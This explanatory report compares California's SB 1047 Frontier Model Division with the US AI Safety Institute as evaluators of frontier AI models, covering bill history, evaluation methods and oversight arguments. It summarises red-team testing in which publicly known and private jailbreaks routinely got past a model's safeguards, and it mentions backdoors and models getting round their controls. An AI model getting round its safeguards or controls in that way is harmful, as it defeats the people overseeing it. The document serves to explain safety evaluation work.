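# California's planned Frontier Model Division and the US AI Safety Institute: which could have evaluated frontier AI models

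## The two bodies and what it means to evaluate a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2024, the US federal government and California were both working out how to oversee them. The federal government had just set up the AI Safety Institute (the Institute), a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill that would have created the Frontier Model Division (the Division), a state office to oversee the companies that develop these models.

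The Institute existed and tested models, but it could not compel anyone, and its current list of tasks, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still relies on "voluntary agreements" with developers. The Division would have had state law behind it. Developers would have had to send it their safety plans and report dangerous incidents to it within 72 hours, and the state's Attorney General could have sued those who broke the law. But legislators cut the Division from the bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the rest in September. The Institute has left test reports, but the Division left only bill texts, committee analyses and cost estimates, so any judgement of what it could have done is a judgement about a plan.

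### Where the Institute and the Division came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, gave NIST assignments with due dates, including benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities and guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). Vice President Kamala Harris announced the Institute the following month. Early in 2024 VentureBeat reported its first appointments, with Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide who had helped drive the executive order, as director and Elham Tabassi of NIST as chief technology officer. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the outlet that the choice of NIST suggested a wish to put science before politics, but that the order had created an "unfunded mandate". Kelly's slides in Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), from that June, set out a plan for offices in San Francisco and Washington and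 a new government capability to test frontier models directly, beginning with abilities that could threaten national security. The Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as NIST records, and has since taken the name CAISSI.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. On June 18 the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–0 with amendments that put the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and required third-party audits from 2028. The bill changed more when it left the appropriations committee on August 15. According to Tech Policy Press, it lost the Division itself, criminal penalties for perjury, and the Attorney General's power to seek civil penalties before any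 harm had occurred. Developers would now owe "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". The Assembly passed this version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 on August 29. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his message, quoted in IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* (2024), he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

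All these versions of the bill applied only to "covered models", but the definition changed. In April, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it included any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill had dropped the benchmark clause and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The August text, which Morgan Lewis (2024) summarised, added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning.

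The June bill also regulated computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. The executive order also used the 10^26 threshold, and Morgan Lewis judged in August 2024 that no existing model had crossed it. The $100 million price condition would have kept the bill from covering smaller and smaller companies as computing grew cheaper. A state agency could have revised the operations threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million figure.

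This definition is based on inputs, so a developer can determine whether a model falls under it from a count of operations and a price list, before anyone evaluates the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, instead counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, on the ground that capabilities bear more directly on risk than spending does. Applying that definition requires evaluating the system's capabilities.

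### One model through an evaluation

An evaluation is a set of structured tests that measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Government testers now broadly agree on the order of work. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance that the Institute, by then renamed CAISI, published in January 2026. The guidance divides an evaluation into three steps: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In the autumn of 2024, for example, during its first year, the Institute and its British counterpart tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on October 22. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards.

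Evaluators begin by choosing a danger and narrowing it to something they can measure. "Help with a cyberattack" is too broad to score, so the UK institute split it into nine skills, such as finding a vulnerability, exploiting it, and moving through a network, and tested six of them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is a group of government testing bodies, calls what is being measured the "measurement construct". It advises evaluators to define the construct before testing, because it limits what they can claim afterwards.

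Evaluators also need tasks. The UK institute used 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a random string in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. A computer can grade the result by checking whether the model produced the string. Fifteen of the challenges came from a public competition, so there was a record of how human contestants had done. Experts wrote the other 32 privately, to match plausible kinds of misuse and to lower the chance that the answers were in the model's training data. Reviewers rated the skill each task required, from none, through "apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience) and "practitioner" (three to ten), up to that of a well-resourced nation state. The US institute ran a separate set of 40 public challenges.

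The next step, and the one outsiders most easily overlook, is drawing out a model's full ability, which testers call *capability elicitation*. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may have been badly worded or a tool may have timed out. In the 2024 test, the evaluators gave the model a command line and other software tools and ran it in a loop. The model reasoned about the situation and proposed an action, the test system carried out the action in a sealed virtual computer, and the result became part of the next prompt. Staff first tried this on a separate development set of tasks, read through the logs by hand, fixed the prompts and environments, and only then ran the full test. The separate set matters because, as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warn, poor elicitation hides abilities and elicitation fitted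 too closely to the test also misleads evaluators.

The biology part of the same exercise shows how much this work can change a result. When the Institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet programming tools for handling genetic data, the model's score on questions about DNA and protein sequences rose from well below that of human experts to slightly above it. The same tools made no clear difference on questions about cloning. The UK institute also tried a slower method on cyber tasks that the model had failed alone. A human tester gave hints, or stepped in when the model got stuck, to find out how little help it needed to succeed.

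A raw score means little without a comparison, so evaluators compare a model with people, earlier models, or both. The UK institute counted a task as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. The new Claude solved 90% of the tasks at the level of a technical non-expert, compared with 82% for its predecessor and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. At apprentice level the figures were 36%, 29% and 0%, but there were only 14 tasks, so the new Claude solved about one more than its predecessor. On the US institute's own 40 challenges, the new model solved 32.5% and the best comparison model 35%, which puts the new model one task behind. Neither result shows whether the upgrade made the model more dangerous.

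Tasks have grown since then. In July 2026 the UK institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. This test is much closer to a real break-in than finding a hidden string is, but the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

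Evaluators separately test safeguards to find out whether a model that can do something harmful will do it for whoever asks. Developers train models to refuse such requests and often add filters. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers had the filters on the American models switched off, because a refusal would have hidden the ability they wanted to measure. To test the safeguards, evaluators leave them on and attack them with *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to get past a refusal. In 2024 the Institute tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in most cases they worked. The UK institute, which added private ones, could "routinely" get round the safeguards, according to the summary in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

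The last step is the report. The two institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their report on November 19, four weeks after the release. They warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. They had tested a few domains, for a limited time, on a version that might differ from the final one. They had also spent far less per task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of the model than they did. An evaluation of this kind produces measurements, and someone else has to decide what level of ability is too much and what to do about it.

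### Reading the paperwork and checking compliance

A state official could also learn a good deal about a model without running any tests, by reading what its developer had written. SB 1047 relied heavily on such documents. Under the June text, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol before training began, naming the tests it would run. After training, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have sent the Division the protocol, followed by a certification of compliance every year, and the Division would have reviewed these documents.

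A third-party audit is different again. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper recommends that frontier audits also test the models. SB 1047 called for something narrower, a certificate of compliance from a private auditor accredited by the Division.

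Suppose a developer's protocol promises a set of cyber tasks, and the developer runs them with one attempt each and no software tools. A reviewer who reads the protocol finds a test for cyberattacks in it, and an auditor confirms that the developer ran the test as written. The model scores low, so both may sign off on it, even though it would have solved many more of the tasks with ten attempts and a command line. An expert reviewer might notice the weakness in the method, but would have to run the tasks again to learn how much it mattered. Review and audit can assess things that no test of a model can, such as how well a company guards its systems against theft, but they do not replace an evaluation, and they require different people.

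### What an evaluator needs

With *query access*, an evaluator can send a model inputs and read its outputs. The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked this way. With *weight access*, the evaluator gets the model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access more finely, into three levels. "Black-box" access is query access, sometimes to a version of the model without its refusals. "Grey-box" access adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. "White-box" access lets the evaluator inspect and change all of the model's internal activity. Queries alone can miss things because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible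 inputs. The paper notes that such methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Deeper access raises the risk that someone steals or reconstructs the model, but a developer can reduce this risk by letting evaluators use white-box tools remotely while the parameters stay on its own servers. Evaluators hardly need permission to study open-weight models, since the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

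This section compares the Institute and the Division on four things that evaluation requires. The first is money and staff, because people have to write the private tasks and read the logs. The second is expertise, since a fully staffed body may still have no one who can tell a weak model from a weak prompt. The third is access, which depends on what a developer will grant or the law can require, and on whether it comes before or after the model's release. The fourth is computing. The network attack in the Kimi K3 test allowed 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, so ten attempts by a single model could use a billion. An evaluator with query access can usually run the model on the developer's machines, but one that holds the weights needs its own. SB 1047 also proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that might have supplied them.

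## The arguments for federal, state and private evaluation

In the summer of 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to rewrite it, and Senator Wiener defended it. All three wanted someone to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. They disagreed over which public bodies had, or could hire, the expertise to oversee that testing. The debate continued after the bill failed, and by 2026 much of it was about another option, private evaluators working under government rules.

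### The federal case

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter of August 21 that federal agencies, rather than a state, could best manage dangers such as biological weapons. It named several, including the Institute, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies. It warned that if states competed for "scarce talent and resources", they would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies".

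If the country has only enough specialists in both pathogens and language models to staff one good testing team, splitting them evenly between federal and California offices may leave each office with people who can read a test report but nobody who can design the next test. A single team would also test models from every developer, and could use what it learned from one model when testing another.

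AI specialists were hard for governments to hire. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis of the bill quoted a Washington Post report that nearly 70% of people with doctorates in AI went into private industry, compared with 21% two decades earlier. But these figures suggest that the Institute competed for staff mainly with the industry it wanted to test. A state office would probably have been a much smaller competitor.

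The federal government has a firmer advantage in its access to classified information. To judge whether a model really helps someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which anyone can look up. Governments classify part of that knowledge, and a state office could use it only with federal clearances and cooperation. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts, partly because they have access to classified systems. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies know unpublished methods, but the 40 hacking challenges that the Institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 were public, so in principle a university or a private firm could have run them.

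Developers also had a practical reason to prefer one tester. In the spring of 2024, a coalition of industry associations told the Senate committee that NIST was already writing testing guidelines, and that a second set from California would cause confusion about which to follow. It wanted the state to wait until the Institute had finished its work. The problem gets worse with more states, since fifty testing offices could mean fifty requests for access to an unreleased model, and every new connection would give thieves another chance to steal it.

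SB 1047 would not have caused that problem, because it left the testing to developers and asked them for documents. OpenAI later accepted state laws of this kind. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid requirements that duplicated those of other governments, and pointed to its commitment to work with the Institute on evaluations. By July 2026, Lehane was praising the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois because they resembled one another. He still wanted the federal government to lead the testing, which he thought required expertise, resources and access that "no state can fully replicate". Duplication is therefore a strong objection to fifty state laboratories, but a much weaker one to fifty similar reporting laws.

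Some members of Congress doubted that anyone was ready to evaluate these models with confidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that developers would have to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on August 19, after the Division had been removed from the bill, and still opposed it. They pointed to NIST's work on AI risk and to the scientists and engineers they had consulted on the committee's staff. Both had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but they thought the state should defer to Congress on this subject.

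Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered the point about missing guidance. Wiener wrote that NIST had in July published a detailed draft on the misuse of such models, and that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never act. Lofgren was right that the science was young, but this was a reason for caution at every level of government, since a federal office in 2024 had the same immature benchmarks. It favoured the federal side only in that NIST already had the job of improving those benchmarks.

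NIST also had experience of testing other technologies. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), it has evaluated facial recognition algorithms since 2017. Developers submit them voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. The commentary proposed that a permanent federal institute do something similar for frontier models, and argued that only a government agency has the standing to bring companies, academics and officials together to agree on what to measure. The Institute's consortium had more than 280 member organisations, which is some evidence of that standing. Frontier models are harder to test, though, because testers of facial recognition already know which photographs show the same person, while nobody knows in advance how much a model would help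 a terrorist.

Governor Newsom adopted only part of the federal case in his veto message. He cited the Institute's work on guidance about national security risks as one of several expert efforts under way, but wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, as long as it rested on evidence and science. On capacity, he objected that the state did not yet understand the models well enough to regulate them in this way. After the veto he convened a group of experts and asked them, according to Senator Wiener's office, for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities". Lofgren welcomed the veto and went further than Newsom, repeating in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that the issue belonged at the federal level.

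### Anthropic's objections to the Division

Anthropic, which the Division would have overseen, made the most detailed criticism of it as an organisation. On July 23, 2024, the company wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators made amendments that included eliminating the Division (Anthropic, 2024).

Anthropic described the mandate of the Division and the other state agencies as "broad yet vague". The agencies would have had to define standards in a fast-moving field with no established best practices, and they lacked "firsthand experience developing frontier models". The company feared that such a body might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, or might follow a political agenda, and that developers would then have to comply with useless or harmful rules.

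Anthropic offered its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence. The policy sets out how the company tests each generation of models and when it must tighten its safeguards. Anthropic's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining it, but still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. If a developer could not write clear rules for its own models, an outside office with less information would probably do worse. Anthropic also thought it impractical to describe every test in full before a training run that might last several months.

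The company's alternative would have needed very little state expertise. Developers would decide what went into their safety protocols and publish them. The state would act against developers that published no protocol, failed to follow theirs or lied about it, and could also step in when a catastrophe was imminent. A court would judge whether testing had been good enough, but only after a catastrophe. It would consider the quality of the developer's protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

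Anthropic had an interest in a weaker overseer, although in the same letter it said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks. Its criticism was aimed at an office that would write and enforce standards, which leaves open whether a state could learn to test models. Testing a frontier model takes some, but not all, of the same skills as building one.

Legislators removed the Division three weeks later. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, attributed the change to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he wrote that GovOps took over what the sponsors considered the Division's three most important jobs: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which had been above the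 Division, grew from five members to nine, with added expertise in weapons of mass destruction, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety.

In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked the Division's remaining powers. GovOps's guidance would not bind developers, but its rules would bind private auditors, whose audits were compulsory. Auditors would also have to check compliance with the whole bill, including its general duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic's best guess was that this arrangement would not lead to needless enforcement before any harm had occurred, but it found the wording ambiguous. It thought the arrangement could produce good standards and a working audit profession if done well, but could draw auditors away from the main safety questions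 if done badly. It was also uneasy that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before anyone had come to harm.

Anthropic wrote that national security risks "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. It suggested that California could draw on the guidance the Institute was likely to develop from its work with AI companies.

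### The state case

Wiener's main argument was that there was no federal law to defer to. He told Lofgren that, apart from the ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of floppy disks. California, he said, had repeatedly stepped in, on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. He has been right about frontier AI so far, since none of the main bills in Congress to regulate frontier models had become law by early December 2026.

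The federal alternative was voluntary. The Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, but a developer could refuse to sign, and a later administration could lose interest in the agreements. Wiener wrote that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". Even the Brookings commentary, which favoured a federal body, described the Institute as temporary and urged Congress to write it into law.

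Many of the developers were also in California. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no state was better placed to take this on, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called California "a natural place for that to start". But Wiener explained to Lofgren that the bill's duties would have applied to any developer of a covered model that did business in the state, wherever the company trained the model. Location matters more for an evaluator's capacity, because the engineers it might hire or consult live nearby. This advantage is easy to copy, and the Institute had already planned an office in San Francisco.

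The state's best answer to the argument about scarce experts was that the Division would not need many of them. Wiener stressed that the bill did not require a licence or the government's prior approval. Developers would test their own models and take reasonable steps against any dangers they found, as the largest had already promised the White House. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made the same point in a letter to the state's leaders, calling the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". If the Division only read developers' results, it would not have had to build hacking challenges or run a model ten times on each one. It would also have had few results to read, because Wiener expected the bill to cover only "a very small handful" of developers.

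The Division could also have borrowed expertise. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office said that the bill would carry forward the work of the Institute's consortium and put the resulting best practices into state law. Under the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April, a developer had to account for known weaknesses in its tests before it could certify its model as free of hazardous capabilities. If the Institute, the Division or another developer of a comparable model had already identified a weakness, the developer could not rely on a certification that ignored it and proved wrong. For example, if the Institute had found that a common test for cyber abilities gave misleadingly low scores when models had no software tools, every covered developer doing business in California would have had to take that into account, without the state having to run a test itself.

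This answers OpenAI's letter better than Wiener's public reply did. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his press release, Wiener objected that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision of the bill. That was nearly true, but it didn't address OpenAI's argument that a state should not be doing this work, however well it wrote the bill.

Both committees were less confident than Wiener that a small office could handle the work. The Senate committee thought the job required such technical sophistication that independent audits might be critical, along with "building up the resources" of the Division. It quoted the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, which wanted either the Division or accredited outsiders to check compliance so that large technology companies would not be "grading their own homework". In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer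 Protection was concerned that the paperwork could overwhelm the Division if models above the computing threshold turned out to be common and harmless. The committee therefore gave the Division power to adjust the threshold.

That power would have made the job harder, because to set the threshold well, the Division's staff would have had to judge how much computing makes a model dangerous and how much fine-tuning can turn a safe model into a dangerous one. The committee admitted that the existing fine-tuning figure might be far too high. A reviewing office can be much smaller than a laboratory, but a few of its people have to be as good as the laboratory's, or they will miss a badly designed test.

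### Private evaluators under government supervision

If governments struggle to hire such people, they could rely on private evaluators instead. A private evaluator can set its own salaries and hire without going through civil-service procedures, so it should be able to hire faster and compete better with the AI companies for staff. It can also work for several developers and governments at once. The government would then decide which evaluators are qualified, set the rules and check the results.

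Private evaluators were already at work in 2024. In its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Center for AI Safety mentioned METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that had done early safety testing on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In early 2025, the security firm Enkrypt AI tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it more likely than comparable American models to produce harmful material and malicious code. The Brookings commentary called this testing "a public service", although it was written to argue for a federal institute.

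California returned to the idea in 2026 with a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would create a state commission to write standards for AI auditors and designate the most capable of them as "independent verification organizations". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney wanted standards from outside experts who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Another supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, added that technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before anyone carried them out, while a commission could keep revising its standards. These supporters said more about adapting quickly than about pay. The advantage in hiring is plausible, but they did not measure it.

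Anthropic had by then moved a long way towards supporting compulsory outside testing. In 2024 it had wanted to experiment before anyone fixed the standards. In June 2026, as the committee reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a qualified third party to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, an evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, and would publish its own review.

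The obvious weakness of private evaluation is that a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can also replace it, so an evaluator that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 has this problem because it requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest and explain how it manages them, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust an audit, but the developer still hires and pays the auditor.

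Supporters of private evaluation have responded by proposing several safeguards. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. It also suggests that governments pay for the work or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single company. McNerney's commission would write procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest. The final version of SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek penalties from auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations.

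Changing who pays evaluators addresses their incentive to go easy on developers. Penalties are less useful because an evaluator can go easy on a developer without lying, by running a weak test and truthfully reporting a low score. To catch this, the accrediting body would need people who understand elicitation well enough to repeat some of the work. Government therefore still needs experts under this system, though fewer of them.

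Opponents also doubted that there were enough private evaluators to accredit. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations, writing about a companion bill, called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and short of both standards and resources. If they are right, a legal requirement for evaluations would at first create demand that nobody could meet, and private evaluators would face the same shortage of experts as government. The Chamber similarly objected to McNerney's seven-member commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough to judge audits in medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI, while established standards organisations draw on thousands of experts. In response, the committee suggested more staff or specialist working groups. The objection is weaker for a body that deals only with frontier models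 and a few catastrophic risks, as the Division would have done.

Private evaluators could work under either level of government. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have a federal centre license independent verification organisations and also evaluate models itself. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year. OpenAI's position in 2026 supports independent audits under state laws and federal testing of the most advanced models. Both plans keep some testing inside government, where staff can have security clearances and do not depend on a developer's fees.

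### The questions of fact

The strength of these arguments depends on each body's tasks and budget. OpenAI's warning that states would dilute scarce expertise depends on whether the Division would have needed the same people as the Institute. An office that reviews documents competes with a laboratory for some of the same staff, but not all. The case for pooling experts in Washington is weak if Congress did not give the Institute enough money to hire them, as is the case for a small state office if it could not afford even a few.

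Anthropic doubted the Division's competence, but the force of that objection depends on what expertise the Institute had in 2024 and how it had acquired it. The Institute was also new, and if it built up its skills within a year, a state body might have done the same. Wiener's distrust of voluntary testing may be right in principle but matter little in practice if developers gave the Institute their models before release, with enough access to test them properly. State law might have entitled the Division only to documents, not to the models themselves. It is also unclear which body would have lasted longer. The Institute began without its own statute, under a president who left office fourteen months later. The Division would have had a statute, but the legislature dropped it while writing the bill.

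## What the Division and the Institute were each assigned to do

The Division would not have tested models. The bill's version history lists ten amended texts between March and August 2024. The versions of February, April 8, June 5 and July 3, and the final bill, all left testing to the developers and gave the Division no right to query a model or inspect its weights. The Institute's job was to test models, but it had no power to make a developer hand one over.

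### The Division from February to July 2024

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which oversees state computing projects, and gave it twelve duties. The Division would review developers' annual certifications of compliance and publish a summary of its findings. It would advise the Attorney General on possible violations, issue guidance and standards, and publish incident reports without the developers' names. It would also accredit outside parties to certify that developers followed its standards, though developers would not have to use them. Its other duties included hosting confidential meetings for developers to compare safety practices, watching for new risks, drafting jury instructions and charging fees to cover its costs.

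Developers would run the tests. A developer that could rule out dangerous capabilities could make a "positive safety determination", which exempted it from most of the bill's requirements. It could do this even before training if it expected the model to score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked such capabilities. Otherwise it had to test the model after training. If it then judged the model safe, it had to send the Division its methods and results.

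The Division could have influenced those tests through its guidance. Under both the February and April 8 texts, developers without a safety determination had to implement all applicable guidance from the Division and NIST, and their safety protocols had to meet any further criteria the Division set. The Division could therefore have told developers, for example, to give a model software tools and ten attempts at each hacking task. It could also have required them to include in their annual certification any other information it considered useful. But it could not have rerun the tests, because the bill gave outsiders no access to the model, even though each protocol had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

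The June 5 text no longer included the confidential meetings or the duty to watch for new risks. It gave the Division until July 1, 2026, to issue guidance on which benchmarks and technical thresholds would show that a model qualified for the exemption, now called a "limited duty exemption". This was the closest the Division came to designing tests, because its staff would have had to decide which benchmarks mattered and what score was low enough. The Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption on June 18, which also ended this duty. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to vouch for a model that did not yet exist. It also saw little sense in exempting some large models from a bill based on the assumption that large models were risky.

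The same amendments moved the Division into the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the parent agency of the Department of Technology, and gave it two new powers. From 2027 it could change the computing threshold that decided which models the bill covered. It would also accredit auditors, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from one of these auditors to use or release a covered model. The committee reasoned that the Division would now decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them, so it placed the Board of Frontier Models above the Division. The Governor would appoint three of the five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one. These seats represented groups with an interest in the rules, and none required experience in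 testing models.

Of all the provisions in these texts, the auditor's certificate came closest to a veto over releases, though private auditors would have held that power. The July 3 text replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, and replaced accreditation with guidance on how to conduct the audit. Developers now only had to "consider" the Division's guidance, but the guidance could still contain "more specific" requirements, which left its legal weight unclear. The July 3 text also dropped the clause that let the Division ask for other useful information. The Division could still demand records from the operators of large computing clusters, who had to keep details of any customer able to train a covered model. It ranked higher in the state government than it had in the spring, but had less say over how developers tested.

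Penalties were always a matter for the Attorney General and the courts. Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of a model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Division could advise the Attorney General to sue, but could not impose a fine or stop a release itself.

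### What remained after August

When legislators removed the Division, they gave GovOps its work on the computing threshold, auditors and safety guidance. The final text required GovOps to complete all three by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The Board had to approve the results before they took effect. The enlarged Board would have included new experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, as well as two academics with expertise in AI, whereas the bill texts had never set qualifications for the Division's staff.

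The audit rules would now bind auditors, and compulsory audits would begin in January 2026, two years earlier than before. But GovOps had until January 2027 to write the rules, so auditors could have worked for a year without them.

Developers would send their paperwork to the Attorney General instead of the Division. It would include an annual statement of compliance, safety incident reports, and redacted copies of safety protocols and audit reports. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted versions. But the final bill assigned nobody to review the statements each year and publish findings, or to advise the Attorney General on technical violations. It also dropped the anonymised incident reports, the guidance on AI emergencies, the two advisory committees, the jury instructions and the fees.

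The loss of the annual review did the most to weaken the state's ability to judge models. A law office would have received descriptions of tests for biological and cyber capabilities, with no technical office to help interpret them. It could have hired consultants. As Calvin explained, developers also now had to publish their redacted protocols and audit reports. Outside researchers could have spotted a weak test in these documents, unless the developer had redacted the details that made it weak.

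### What the duties required people to know

Any state agency could have done some of the Division's work, such as charging fees and adjusting the bill's dollar amounts for inflation. Lawyers could have drafted most of the jury instructions. But the July text also called for those instructions to help jurors decide whether a developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of similar developers. Whoever wrote that part would have had to read all the protocols and understand the tests in them.

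Reviewing the annual certifications would require similar knowledge. Each certification had to describe the harms the model might cause, the risk that the developer's own protocol would fail to prevent them, and the tests behind these judgements. A reviewer would need to ask how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. People who have run evaluations would know to ask these questions, and could do so without a laboratory.

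How much expertise the Attorney General needed from the Division would have depended on the case. A missing certification is easy to prove, but showing that a developer released a model with an "unreasonable risk" of enabling mass casualties is much harder and would have taken specialists in weapons or hacking as well as in AI.

The bill defined incidents to include the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Investigating incident reports would have required staff who could read technical logs to tell a broken software tool from a model that had got round its controls. Publishing the reports anonymously would also have been difficult. Wiener expected the bill to cover only a handful of developers, so readers could often have guessed which one was involved.

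For its emergency guidance, the Division would have had to describe the kinds of AI event that might justify a state of emergency and the orders the Governor could then give. An obvious order would be to shut down a model, but the final bill noted that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure that depended on it. Someone advising the Governor would therefore have to know which hospitals or power companies were using the model.

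Auditor accreditation looks more familiar, since governments already accredit professionals in other fields and know how to write rules on independence and record-keeping. But to judge whether an auditor is competent to assess a cyber evaluation, the Division would have needed at least a few people who could do the assessment themselves.

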